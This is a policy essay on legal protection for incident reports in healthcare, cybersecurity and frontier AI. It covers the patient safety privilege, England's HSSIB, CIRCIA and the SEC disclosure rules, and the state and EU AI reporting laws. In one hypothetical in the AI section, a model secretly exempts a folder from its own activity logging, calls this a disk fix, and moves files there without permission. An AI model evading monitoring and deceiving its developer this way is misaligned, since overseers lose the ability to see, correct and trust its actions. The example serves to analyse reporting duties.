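A Florida appeal court narrowed the effect of *Charles* in a case about a baby who needed resuscitation at birth and was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. Twelve days after the birth, a hospital employee wrote a safety report, which the hospital sent to its PSO. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, Judge Nordby (2022) held that the report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. State law required a report only for certain outcomes, such as brain or spinal damage, and the parents could not see this one partly because nobody had diagnosed such an outcome when the employee wrote it. One of three judges dissented, and the court referred the questions to Florida's supreme court.

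In May 2024 a federal appeal court ruled for another Florida provider, BayCare, which a doctor, Tara Loux, was suing over her dismissal. The trial judge had granted her access to BayCare's database of medical mishaps, and the appeal court told him to withdraw that order. According to Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections*, it held that a document need not serve only the PSO to be privileged, and that HHS's 2016 guidance was not law. The trial judge then read the files and found them privileged, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024) reports. As a result, a doctor may be unable to contest her dismissal using safety data that the hospital was free to consult when it decided to dismiss her.

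Kentucky's supreme court returned to the subject in December 2025. Marietta Jones, a patient whose liver disease had left her confused, had fallen on the way to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her. Staff discovered the next day that her hip was fractured. She did not remember the fall, and her medical record did not show where or how she fell. The hospital had an 8-page incident report that staff had written the same day, and a 40-page root cause analysis. The trial judge ordered the hospital to disclose the whole report and the factual parts of the analysis.

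Justice Bisig (2025), in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, let Jones have the report because state regulations required hospitals to track incidents. But she withheld the entire analysis because the Act has no exception for facts inside a privileged document, even if a patient shows that she needs them. Jones would have to get any further facts by questioning staff or asking for other records. This rule is workable because patients can get what staff write on the day, while the hospital's later analysis stays private.

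Courts in other states have reached different results. In July 2025 a divided Pennsylvania court found two hospital reports about a birth injury privileged, according to Mealey's *Split Pennsylvania Panel Deems 2 Hospital Reports Privileged In Negligence Suit* (2025). In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network*, New York's first appellate decision on the Act, the judges ordered disclosure, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026).

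In *McGehee v. Farber* (2026), a North Carolina Court of Appeals case, UNC Health resisted a subpoena by producing its agreement with a patient safety organization, its reporting policy and a list of the documents it considered privileged. According to *Legal Sidebar* (2026), published by the business group NC Chamber, the court still narrowed the privilege significantly, and healthcare providers have asked the state's supreme court to review the decision. A hospital group that works in several states therefore cannot promise its nurses that a report will stay private.

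### England's safe space

In England, a public body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), does the analysis. It began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, and it investigates incidents that may hold lessons for the whole health service, without assigning blame. It can compel people to answer questions and hand over documents. It publishes its reports, but courts generally may not use them to decide who is liable.

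HSSIB's "safe space" is a ban on disclosing what its investigators gather, such as a midwife's account of why nobody called a doctor. Breaking it can be a crime. HSSIB may still share material when this is necessary for its investigation, to address a serious and continuing danger to patients, or to prosecute people who obstruct or mislead its investigators. Anyone else who wants the material, including a coroner holding an inquest into the patient's death, has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. An American judge in a civil case has no such discretion once a document counts as patient safety work product.

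Bereaved families and Action against Medical Accidents, a charity that supports injured patients, objected to the safe space because staff might tell investigators things about a child's death that the parents would never hear. The objection was especially strong after the failures at Mid Staffordshire, which relatives had helped to expose. Defenders can reply that the safe space does not cover the hospital's own records, and that English hospitals have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients when care has seriously harmed them. But a hospital can pass on only what it knows, and a midwife may tell HSSIB something that she has kept from her employer.

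In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The FAA gave its pilots' reports to NASA to keep safety reporting separate from enforcement. If the government merges the two bodies, the ban on disclosure could stay in force, but nurses would have to trust investigators not to share what they hear with inspectors in the same organisation.

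### Candour and the patient's claim

The case for privilege depends on whether people report and fix more because of it. In a 2019 review, the inspector general of the US health department found that about 59 per cent of general hospitals were working with a PSO. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and four in five said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. These ratings come from hospitals that chose to take part and benefit from the privilege, and they do not measure how many errors staff leave out. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, conclude that reliance on voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare.

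The inspector general's office also estimated that 27 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm in October 2008, shortly before the federal rule on PSOs took effect, and 25 per cent in October 2018. Hospitals changed in many other ways during that decade, so the small improvement does not show that the Act failed, but it gives little support to the claim that the Act was a large success.

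The evidence that disclosure silences staff is also thin. In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an American Medical Association article, Parks argues that hospitals and doctors share less when lawyers can obtain their reports. In *Wiles*, a judge who agreed with the majority wrote that no health worker would report candidly if she knew that the report would be used against her in litigation. Neither Parks nor the judge gives figures. Florida's hospitals lost much of their protection in 2017, while those in other states kept theirs. Researchers could have compared the number of reports before and after in Florida and its neighbours, but they would have needed the cooperation of the PSOs, which hold the reports in confidence. Even if reporting did fall, the public might reasonably accept that. A Florida court held in 2009 that the voters who approved Amendment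 7 had put a patient's right to know above any chilling effect.

The Act's sponsors claimed that patients would lose nothing. Senator Mike Enzi told the Senate that plaintiffs' lawyers could still obtain whatever they already could. If a root cause analysis exists only because of the privilege, withholding it leaves an injured patient no worse off than she would be without the privilege, and future patients may benefit. But a hospital can also move information from a document that plaintiffs can obtain to a privileged one. After *Kitchen*, a cautious lawyer might tell nurses to keep the incident form to a few lines and save the explanation for the analysis. Jones's claim depended on those 8 pages, and a shorter report could have left her with almost no written account of how her hip was broken.

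A regulator can limit this by specifying what the open record must contain. Kentucky's rule requires only "effective procedures for tracking incidents", so the hospital decides how much to write. HHS urged regulators to work out with providers exactly what information they need, because vague requirements create uncertainty about what is privileged. A state could require hospitals to record the time, the people present, the dose or equipment involved, and the immediate harm, and to give that account to the patient. She would then lose much less if the hospital's discussion of causes stayed private, though she would still struggle to prove that managers had known about the danger and done nothing.

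## Cybersecurity: incident reports that cannot be used against the reporter

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report cyberattacks and protects what they report. By contrast, the main American aviation schemes are voluntary, as is a hospital's decision to send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation. The Act applies to companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare. Once the duty takes effect, they will have to report a substantial attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. In return, the Act restricts what regulators, courts and journalists can do with the report. Denmark has a similar arrangement for its pilots and air traffic controllers.

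### One report and its readers

Suppose a pipeline company finds at 9 a.m. on Monday that intruders have used a stolen password to copy customers' files and lock its billing computers. The account had no second login check. The company must report the attack to CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and CISA must then share the report with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The table shows what each reader may do with the report under section 681e of the Act, which govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* reproduces.

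| Reader | What the reader may do with the report |
|---|---|
| CISA | Look for related attacks and warn other companies, without naming the victim |
| A federal or state regulator | Use it when writing cybersecurity rules, but not to fine or regulate the company |
| A prosecutor | Use it to investigate a crime arising from the attack, but not as evidence in court |
| A customer's lawyer | Nothing, because the lawyer cannot obtain it or the papers the company wrote solely to prepare it |
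| A journalist | Nothing, because federal and state public-records laws do not apply to it |

This is a form of use immunity. The customer's lawyer can still demand the company's login settings and emails, and a regulator can act on what it learns from a customer's complaint. It is less clear whether a regulator may use the report to decide which records to demand. The rule on pilots' reports to NASA bars the FAA from using "information derived therefrom", but the 2022 Act has no such phrase. It bars regulators from using information "obtained solely through" a report to CISA, which a court could read either way.

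The Act also prevents anyone from suing the company for filing the report. This protects the company from, say, a business partner who claims that the filing broke a confidentiality agreement, but not from customers who sue over the theft of their files.

A regulator can get around the bar on enforcement by expressly accepting a report the company filed with CISA in place of its own, which allows it to use that report against the company. Companies have asked the government to cut duplicate reporting, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has promised that the new rule will fit in with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If agencies do this by accepting reports filed with CISA, companies would have less paperwork but could lose their protection from enforcement.

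The duty does not extend to near misses, because the Act's definition of a cyber incident leaves out events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a system (govinfo). If a second login check had stopped the intruders, the company would not have had to report the attack. Such a duty would also leave out most of the blocked actions on an AI developer's list. The Act gives voluntary reports the same protection as compulsory ones, but it uses the same definition for both, so a report of a blocked attack may not be protected.

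### A company that keeps quiet

If CISA has reason to believe, for example from a news story, that a company has hidden an attack, it can ask the company for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish the company for ignoring it. The director can share the subpoenaed answers with prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against the company.

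The threat is weaker than it looks because an answer to the first request gets the same protection as a report filed on time, and the section on non-compliance sets no fine for failing to report. The pipeline company could therefore say nothing on Thursday, wait to see whether CISA noticed, and still be protected if it answered within three days of being asked. In the earlier model of self-reporting, a heavier penalty for concealment reduced the leniency a regulator needed to offer. Here, a company that conceals an incident faces little extra penalty until it ignores the request. Federal contractors may have more to lose, because the Act preserves the government's power to suspend or bar them from contracts.

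The director must also consider how hard it was for the company to tell whether it had suffered a reportable attack, and cannot delegate the decision to issue a subpoena. State and local governments are exempt from these powers, so a city that runs its own water supply could ignore the request. CISA must publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year, so outsiders will be able to see whether it is pursuing companies that fail to report, which they could not easily see at the FAA.

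### Where the two laws stand in late 2026

None of this compulsory reporting has begun. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its September 2026 target for finishing it. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the agency sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Federal civilian agencies must already report incidents under existing rules, and CISA encourages other organisations to report voluntarily.

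CISA estimated that the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act would cover about 316,000 organisations. Companies and members of Congress complained that this was too broad, and the final rule may cover fewer. Because the rule is not yet final, there is no evidence yet on whether companies will report more candidly because of the Act.

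Under an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies may voluntarily share defensive measures and technical details of threats, such as the internet address an attack came from. A company that follows the Act's procedures, which include removing personal information, cannot be sued for sharing this information and does not waive any legal privilege by doing so. States generally may not use what they receive to regulate the company's lawful activity, and their public-records laws do not apply to that information. Because the Act covers threats as well as successful attacks, it protects reports of some near misses that the 2022 Act leaves out.

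However, the original term of the 2015 Act ended on 30 September 2025, and the Act has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew it until 2035, but the Senate has not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

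Industry groups and federal officials have warned that companies would share less if the protection lapsed. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after each lapse would be only a weak test of this, because companies that expected Congress to renew the law might have carried on as usual. But a company deciding today whether to share something that could lead to a lawsuit in three years needs to know that the protection will last, and Congress has given it little reason to expect that.

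### The reports that lawyers prevent

Both Acts cover what a company tells the government. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what a company writes down in the first place. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (who work out how intruders got in), insurers, regulators and others.

After a breach, an American company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators to try to keep their findings out of court. Attorney-client privilege can cover an expert who helps a lawyer give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely. But judges look at whether the investigators were helping the lawyer or doing work the company needed anyway. A report looks like ordinary business if it recommends general improvements or circulates widely among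 the company's computer staff. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report, and lawyers became much less sure that they could protect such reports.

Many breach lawyers now avoid having a final incident report written. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling, but afterwards went without in at least three-quarters. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

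When lawyers did allow a report, they could still dispute its wording. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled two or three days of argument with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators listed nine improvements and the company made three, a victim of a later breach could cite the other six as proof of negligence. So investigators often gave their advice over the telephone, which left the company's staff without a list to track their progress or support requests for money. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out the 7,000 internet addresses that a company needs to block.

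The investigation suffered too. Lawyers often preferred investigators who had never worked for the company, because a court was more likely to see their work as legal support. But these newcomers had to learn the network while the attack was still going on. Some lawyers insisted on being copied into every email. Employees who knew the systems best sometimes had to leave a call as soon as they had answered the question they were asked.

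Worse, which reports were missing depended partly on how good the companies' security had been. Several lawyers said they were unlikely to want a report on a company with very poor security, and more likely to want one on a company that had been well defended. Suppose that 100 companies suffer breaches, half of them having neglected their security, and lawyers commission reports on 20 of the careful companies and 2 of the careless ones. An insurer who read all 22 reports would conclude that 91 per cent of the victims had been careful. In practice insurers almost never saw the reports. They got telephone briefings instead, which one insurer described as a "game of telephone".

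This strongly supports Deming's argument about fear. Companies record less because people deliberately leave information out, which deprives the companies' own engineers of it as well as outsiders. Even a modest legal risk may be enough to cause this. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger because their business depends on it.

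Fear of legal risk had much less effect before a breach. Courts rarely protect routine security tests, and most of the lawyers knew this, but companies kept testing because the benefits far outweighed the risk. However, lawyers toned down the results, and one asked for a terrible assessment to stay in draft. In terms of the earlier model, companies kept looking for faults but recorded less of what they found.

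The interviews cannot show how common each practice is across all breaches, and they left out companies' in-house lawyers. Investigators have a commercial interest in writing reports because, as some of the lawyers complained, a list of recommendations can help them sell further services. Nobody measured whether companies without a report suffered more breaches later.

The lawyers would have courts protect reports more reliably. That would probably bring back some of the missing documents, but the people who could use them might still not see them. To keep the privilege, a company has to let lawyers run the investigation, restrict who sees the findings and avoid sharing them with insurers. These conditions protect the report from plaintiffs but make it much less useful to engineers. Schwarcz and colleagues would therefore protect the work of responding to a breach whether or not a lawyer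 directs it. In exchange, companies would have to disclose a standard set of facts that regulators and plaintiffs could use. American hospitals already have a similar arrangement, in which their analysis of an incident stays private but the patient can obtain the medical record.

They doubt that the 2015 and 2022 Acts will help much, partly because both assume that companies have already documented what went wrong. They also write that the Acts do not stop plaintiffs from obtaining shared information in other lawsuits. That is too harsh on the 2022 Act, which keeps the report and its drafts out of court, though it protects only documents written for the "sole purpose" of reporting. If the pipeline company's engineers write one memo both to explain the break-in to CISA and to guide the redesign of the login system, the customers' lawyer may be able to get it. A cautious lawyer will tell the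 engineers to write the memo only for CISA and discuss the redesign by telephone.

### Four business days

To inform investors quickly, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. According to an explainer from the broadcaster CNA, the company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances.

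Suppose the pipeline company is listed, reports to CISA on Thursday and decides on Friday that the attack is material. By the following Thursday it must describe the attack in a public SEC filing, which anyone can use against it. The customers' lawyer cannot see the CISA report but can read the filing. The filing need not explain that the account lacked a second login check, so investors learn about the damage but may not learn its cause. If the filing understated the damage, the SEC could not use the more candid CISA report to prove it, unless the SEC had agreed to accept CISA reports in place of its own. It would have to build its case from the company's other records.

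Law firms advise companies to handle both duties with one process. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends involving lawyers in assessing how serious an attack is, so that everyone works from the same facts within a privileged investigation. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) suggests listing every reporting duty with its trigger and deadline, and rehearsing an attack under the direction of outside lawyers to help preserve the privilege. This advice is sensible for a company that could face a lawsuit, but it extends the lawyers' control that Schwarcz and colleagues found damaging, and engineers may still have no written account of what went wrong even when their company meets its deadlines.

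The SEC has also sought information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had been the victim of a cyberattack. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) describe this as an abrupt departure from the federal government's usual treatment of victims. Yet a regulator with real power does not always need a protected channel. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he always complied with the SEC's requests, because a bad relationship with the agency would hurt his clients more than losing the privilege. Many lawyers, however, thought it was not worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission, which they considered either too understaffed to prosecute or likely to punish companies however much they cooperated. A state insurance regulator could usually get insurers to share information about their own breaches, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

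## Frontier AI reporting laws and what a developer admits by filing

Under the 2022 cyber law, a regulator may not fine a company based on the company's own report. The frontier AI laws that American states have passed since 2025 contain no such rule. A developer that reports a serious incident to California, New York or Illinois gives the state a written account that its attorney general can use to sue the developer. The European Union has told developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects them less than it seems to.

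### Four reporting duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties, mainly to publish and follow a frontier framework, which explains how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

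All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

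The report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline, but legislators got it cut to 72 hours before she signed the law in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A 2026 amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced most of the law's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, where the original law allowed $10 million, and the limit for each later one is $3 million instead of $30 million.

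Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first to require independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits annually starting in 2028.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance and whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains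 that developers that sign the code must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. A separate article covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission's draft guidance on that article does not apply to general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

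In December 2026 only the Californian and European duties were in force.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Developer becomes aware of a serious incident |
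| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
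| Secrecy from the public | Public-records exemption | Public-records exemption | Public-records exemption | General duty of confidentiality on officials |
| Limit on use against the filer | None | None | None | None in the Act, but the Commission says a report is no admission of wrongdoing |

All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

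The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without risking a penalty under it.

Officials may still pass on reports that are exempt from public-records laws. California may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending its reports to the attorney general, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The states will publish anonymised summaries, starting with California in 2027.

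### Near misses that nobody has to report

Three of the four American categories require harm, and the fourth, deception, covers only a few near misses. The European definition also starts from harm, such as a death, a serious injury to health, or serious damage to property or the environment. But the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, whether or not anybody was hurt. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out these categories, and the table applies them to four events.

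| Event | Reportable in the three states? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to open a password file it does not need, and a block stops it | No | No |
| An agent enters a customer's database and copies records | No, unless the damage is catastrophic | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, if it is serious enough |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
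| A model tampers with its own monitoring and hides it, outside a test | Yes, if catastrophic risk materially increased | Probably not, unless a serious harm or breach follows |

The shorter American deadlines do not lead to more reports of near misses. If an engineer in New York reasonably believes that a model has escaped its controls but knows that it has injured nobody, the developer does not have to report it.

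Regulators may learn of some near misses through other reports. Large developers must send all three states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A careful assessment would mention that a model had repeatedly tried to get round its controls, but the developer decides how much to put in the summary. In Europe, a developer reporting a serious incident must include any connected patterns it found while monitoring the model. These can include data on near misses, but the Commission would receive them only after the harm had happened.

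*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the current law, a developer's agents could take thousands of unauthorised actions in a year and the developer could correctly report none.

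### One report, worked through

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses its newest model to maintain its own software, including the program that logs what its AI agents do. At 10 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, an engineer notices that the program does not record activity in one folder. The model added this exception three weeks earlier and described it as a fix for a slow disk. Since then, the model has been moving files into the folder without permission. Nobody has been hurt, and no test was under way.

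The developer's published framework promises that a person will approve every change a model makes to monitoring software. In December, managers suspended that rule to meet a release date.

If the engineer's findings are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by 10 a.m. on Thursday. California allows 15 days from discovery. The deadline there is 19 January if the developer counts from Monday, or 28 January if it argues that it discovered the incident only when an internal review confirmed the deception on 13 January.

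The hardest part to write is the explanation of why the incident qualifies. The developer has to state that its model used deception, that it subverted monitoring, that this did not happen in a test designed to provoke it, and that catastrophic risk materially increased. No company will want to put the last of these in writing. Its lawyers will examine closely whether the increase was material, because if it was not, the developer has no duty to report. In the earlier model, this is the step at which the penalty would lower q, the share of detected events that a firm records as reportable. If the lawyers decide the increase was not material, the state would have trouble proving them wrong because it would not know there was an incident to check.

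The American reporting rules don't require the developer to explain why nobody caught the change. But an official who reads the report will want to know who approved it, and she can see from the published framework that somebody should have. Failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation in all three states, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first offence. If the developer has also published a statement that it follows its framework, that statement may be a further violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

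The developer could leave the suspended rule out of the report. It would then have to avoid implying that the normal review took place, because the same laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

Several people could use the report against the developer:

- The attorneys general of California and New York could sue over the broken framework. Their colleague in Illinois would receive the report directly, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, so his case would be weaker.
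- If a state passed the report to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency could treat the framework as a broken public promise. It has long brought cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.
- State legislators could call the chief executive to a hearing.
- A customer who blamed the model for a loss could not get the report from the state, but her lawyer could demand the developer's copy in a lawsuit. The three laws do not let her sue for a breach of the reporting law itself, but they leave her other claims alone.

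American rules of evidence generally allow a party's own out-of-court statements to be used against it, so the report would probably be admissible if it was relevant. A jury would then hear the company's own statement that catastrophic risk had materially increased, though the developer could still explain or contradict what it had written.

The penalties give the developer a limited reason to file. If every violation drew the maximum fine in California, a developer that reported an incident would pay $1 million for breaking its framework. One that hid the incident and was caught would pay $2 million, because failing to report would be a second violation. A company that cared only about fines would therefore report if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 50 per cent. In New York, if a court treated the failure to report as a later violation, a developer caught hiding an incident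 would pay $4 million in total, so a 25 per cent chance would be enough.

The chance of discovery may well be that high. The engineer, her manager and the staff who run the monitoring system all know what happened. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report their concerns to the attorney general, although the RAISE Act has no such provision. Members of the public can file reports in all three states. The attorney general may seek less than the maximum from a developer that came forward, since the penalty depends on severity. But none of the laws guarantees a lower penalty for reporting, so a lawyer advising the developer cannot count on one.

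### Who may refuse to answer

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody may be compelled in a criminal case "to be a witness against himself". A developer might object that a compulsory report forces it to do this, but the Supreme Court has held for more than a century that companies do not have this privilege.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a company refused to give a grand jury its papers during an antitrust investigation of the tobacco trade. The Court held that he could not claim the privilege against self-incrimination on the company's behalf. It reasoned that because a company gets its existence and powers from the state, the state may examine how it uses those powers.

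*Braswell v. United States* (1988) extended this to the person holding the papers. Randy Braswell was president and sole shareholder of two small companies, and argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. By five votes to four, the Court ordered him to produce them because he held them as the companies' representative. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had handed over the records, only that the companies had.

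So the developer in the example cannot refuse to file, and its staff cannot withhold its logs just because the logs would embarrass or incriminate them. The engineer has a privilege of her own. Suppose she had suspended the review rule herself and then told an auditor that it was still in force. If a state investigator asked her about it, she could refuse to answer because her answer might help convict her of fraud. In a civil case, a court may be allowed to draw an unfavourable conclusion from her silence. Her employer can usually dismiss her for refusing to answer its own questions, because the Fifth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

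Even individuals get little protection for records and reports that a regulatory law requires. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. The government demanded the records and used them to convict him of violating those controls. The Court upheld the conviction, again by five votes to four, because the law required such records for a proper regulatory purpose and they had taken on a public character.

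*California v. Byers* (1971) applied similar reasoning to a report. A California law required any driver in an accident that damaged property to stop and give his name and address. Byers was charged with failing to do so, and argued that stopping could have exposed him to prosecution for the careless overtaking that caused the crash. The Court ruled against him, although no single opinion had a majority. Four justices thought the law regulated all drivers and did not target people suspected of crime. The fifth, John Harlan, accepted that stopping carried a real risk of self-incrimination, but thought the state's need for the information outweighed it.

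The Constitution limits what the government can require people to report. In *Marchetti* and *Grosso*, both decided in 1968, the Supreme Court ruled for gamblers who had not complied with a federal gambling tax. Gambling was a crime almost everywhere, so registering for the tax amounted to confessing. Training a large model, by contrast, is legal, and the reporting laws exist mainly to monitor risk. Even a developer who ran the business as an individual would probably lose a constitutional challenge to the duty to report.

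American legislatures are therefore free to require reports without offering immunity in exchange. The immunity in aviation and cybersecurity was a policy choice, made to get better information.

### What "no admission" means in Europe

The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal writes that the Commission is clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Article 55 itself contains nothing on this point.

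Under the assurance, the Commission may not argue that a developer must have broken the law because it filed a report. But the assurance doesn't prevent officials from using the facts in the report to prove an infringement. A European report contains more of those facts than an American one because it must include a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If the model's tampering had caused serious harm in Europe, the developer would have had to tell the Commission about the suspended review rule.

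Germany's data protection act has stronger wording. It bars authorities from using a company's compulsory data breach notice in proceedings to fine the company, unless the company consents. The AI Act has no equivalent rule.

European case law gives companies slightly more protection than the Fifth Amendment does. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company challenged questions the European Commission had asked during a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

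Under the *Orkem* rule, the Commission could probably ask a developer which safeguards failed and when, but could not require it to say whether it had broken Article 55. The Commission would rarely need that answer, because a detailed account of the failure would usually be enough to show a breach. Nobody has tested the rule on the AI Act's reporting duty. The Commission might also argue that a developer that signed the voluntary Code had agreed to provide the details the Code asks for, although Article 55 would require the developer to report even if it had not signed.

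Individuals have a fuller right to silence than companies, and in *DB v Consob* (2021) the Court of Justice declined to apply the narrower company rule to them. Italy's securities regulator had fined a man for insider dealing and added €50,000 because he would not answer its questions. The Court held that a person may refuse to give answers that could establish his liability for an offence with a criminal kind of penalty, even if the penalty is formally administrative. He may not refuse to attend a hearing or use delaying tactics. So a developer's engineer in Paris could refuse to answer questions about her own conduct if her answers could establish her liability for such an offence, while her employer would have to give the facts.

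European developers also risk more by filing a report than American ones. For the developer with $2 billion in revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $60 million, compared with $1 million in California for the same broken promise. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that reports promptly can hope for leniency but is not guaranteed it.

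### What a federal law could change

Congress considered frontier AI bills in 2026, including the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act. How much any such bill protects companies that report depends on whether it copies the 2022 cyber law's limits on using reports in enforcement and in court. A bill with only a public-records exemption would give developers roughly the protection they have now under SB 53.

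A protective federal law could also weaken the state laws without repealing them. California's emergency office may designate a federal law as a substitute if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The test covers only the reporting requirements, not what the government may do with the reports. If Congress created a strict reporting duty with use immunity and California accepted it, developers could report only to the federal government. California's attorney general might then never see an account of the suspended review rule.

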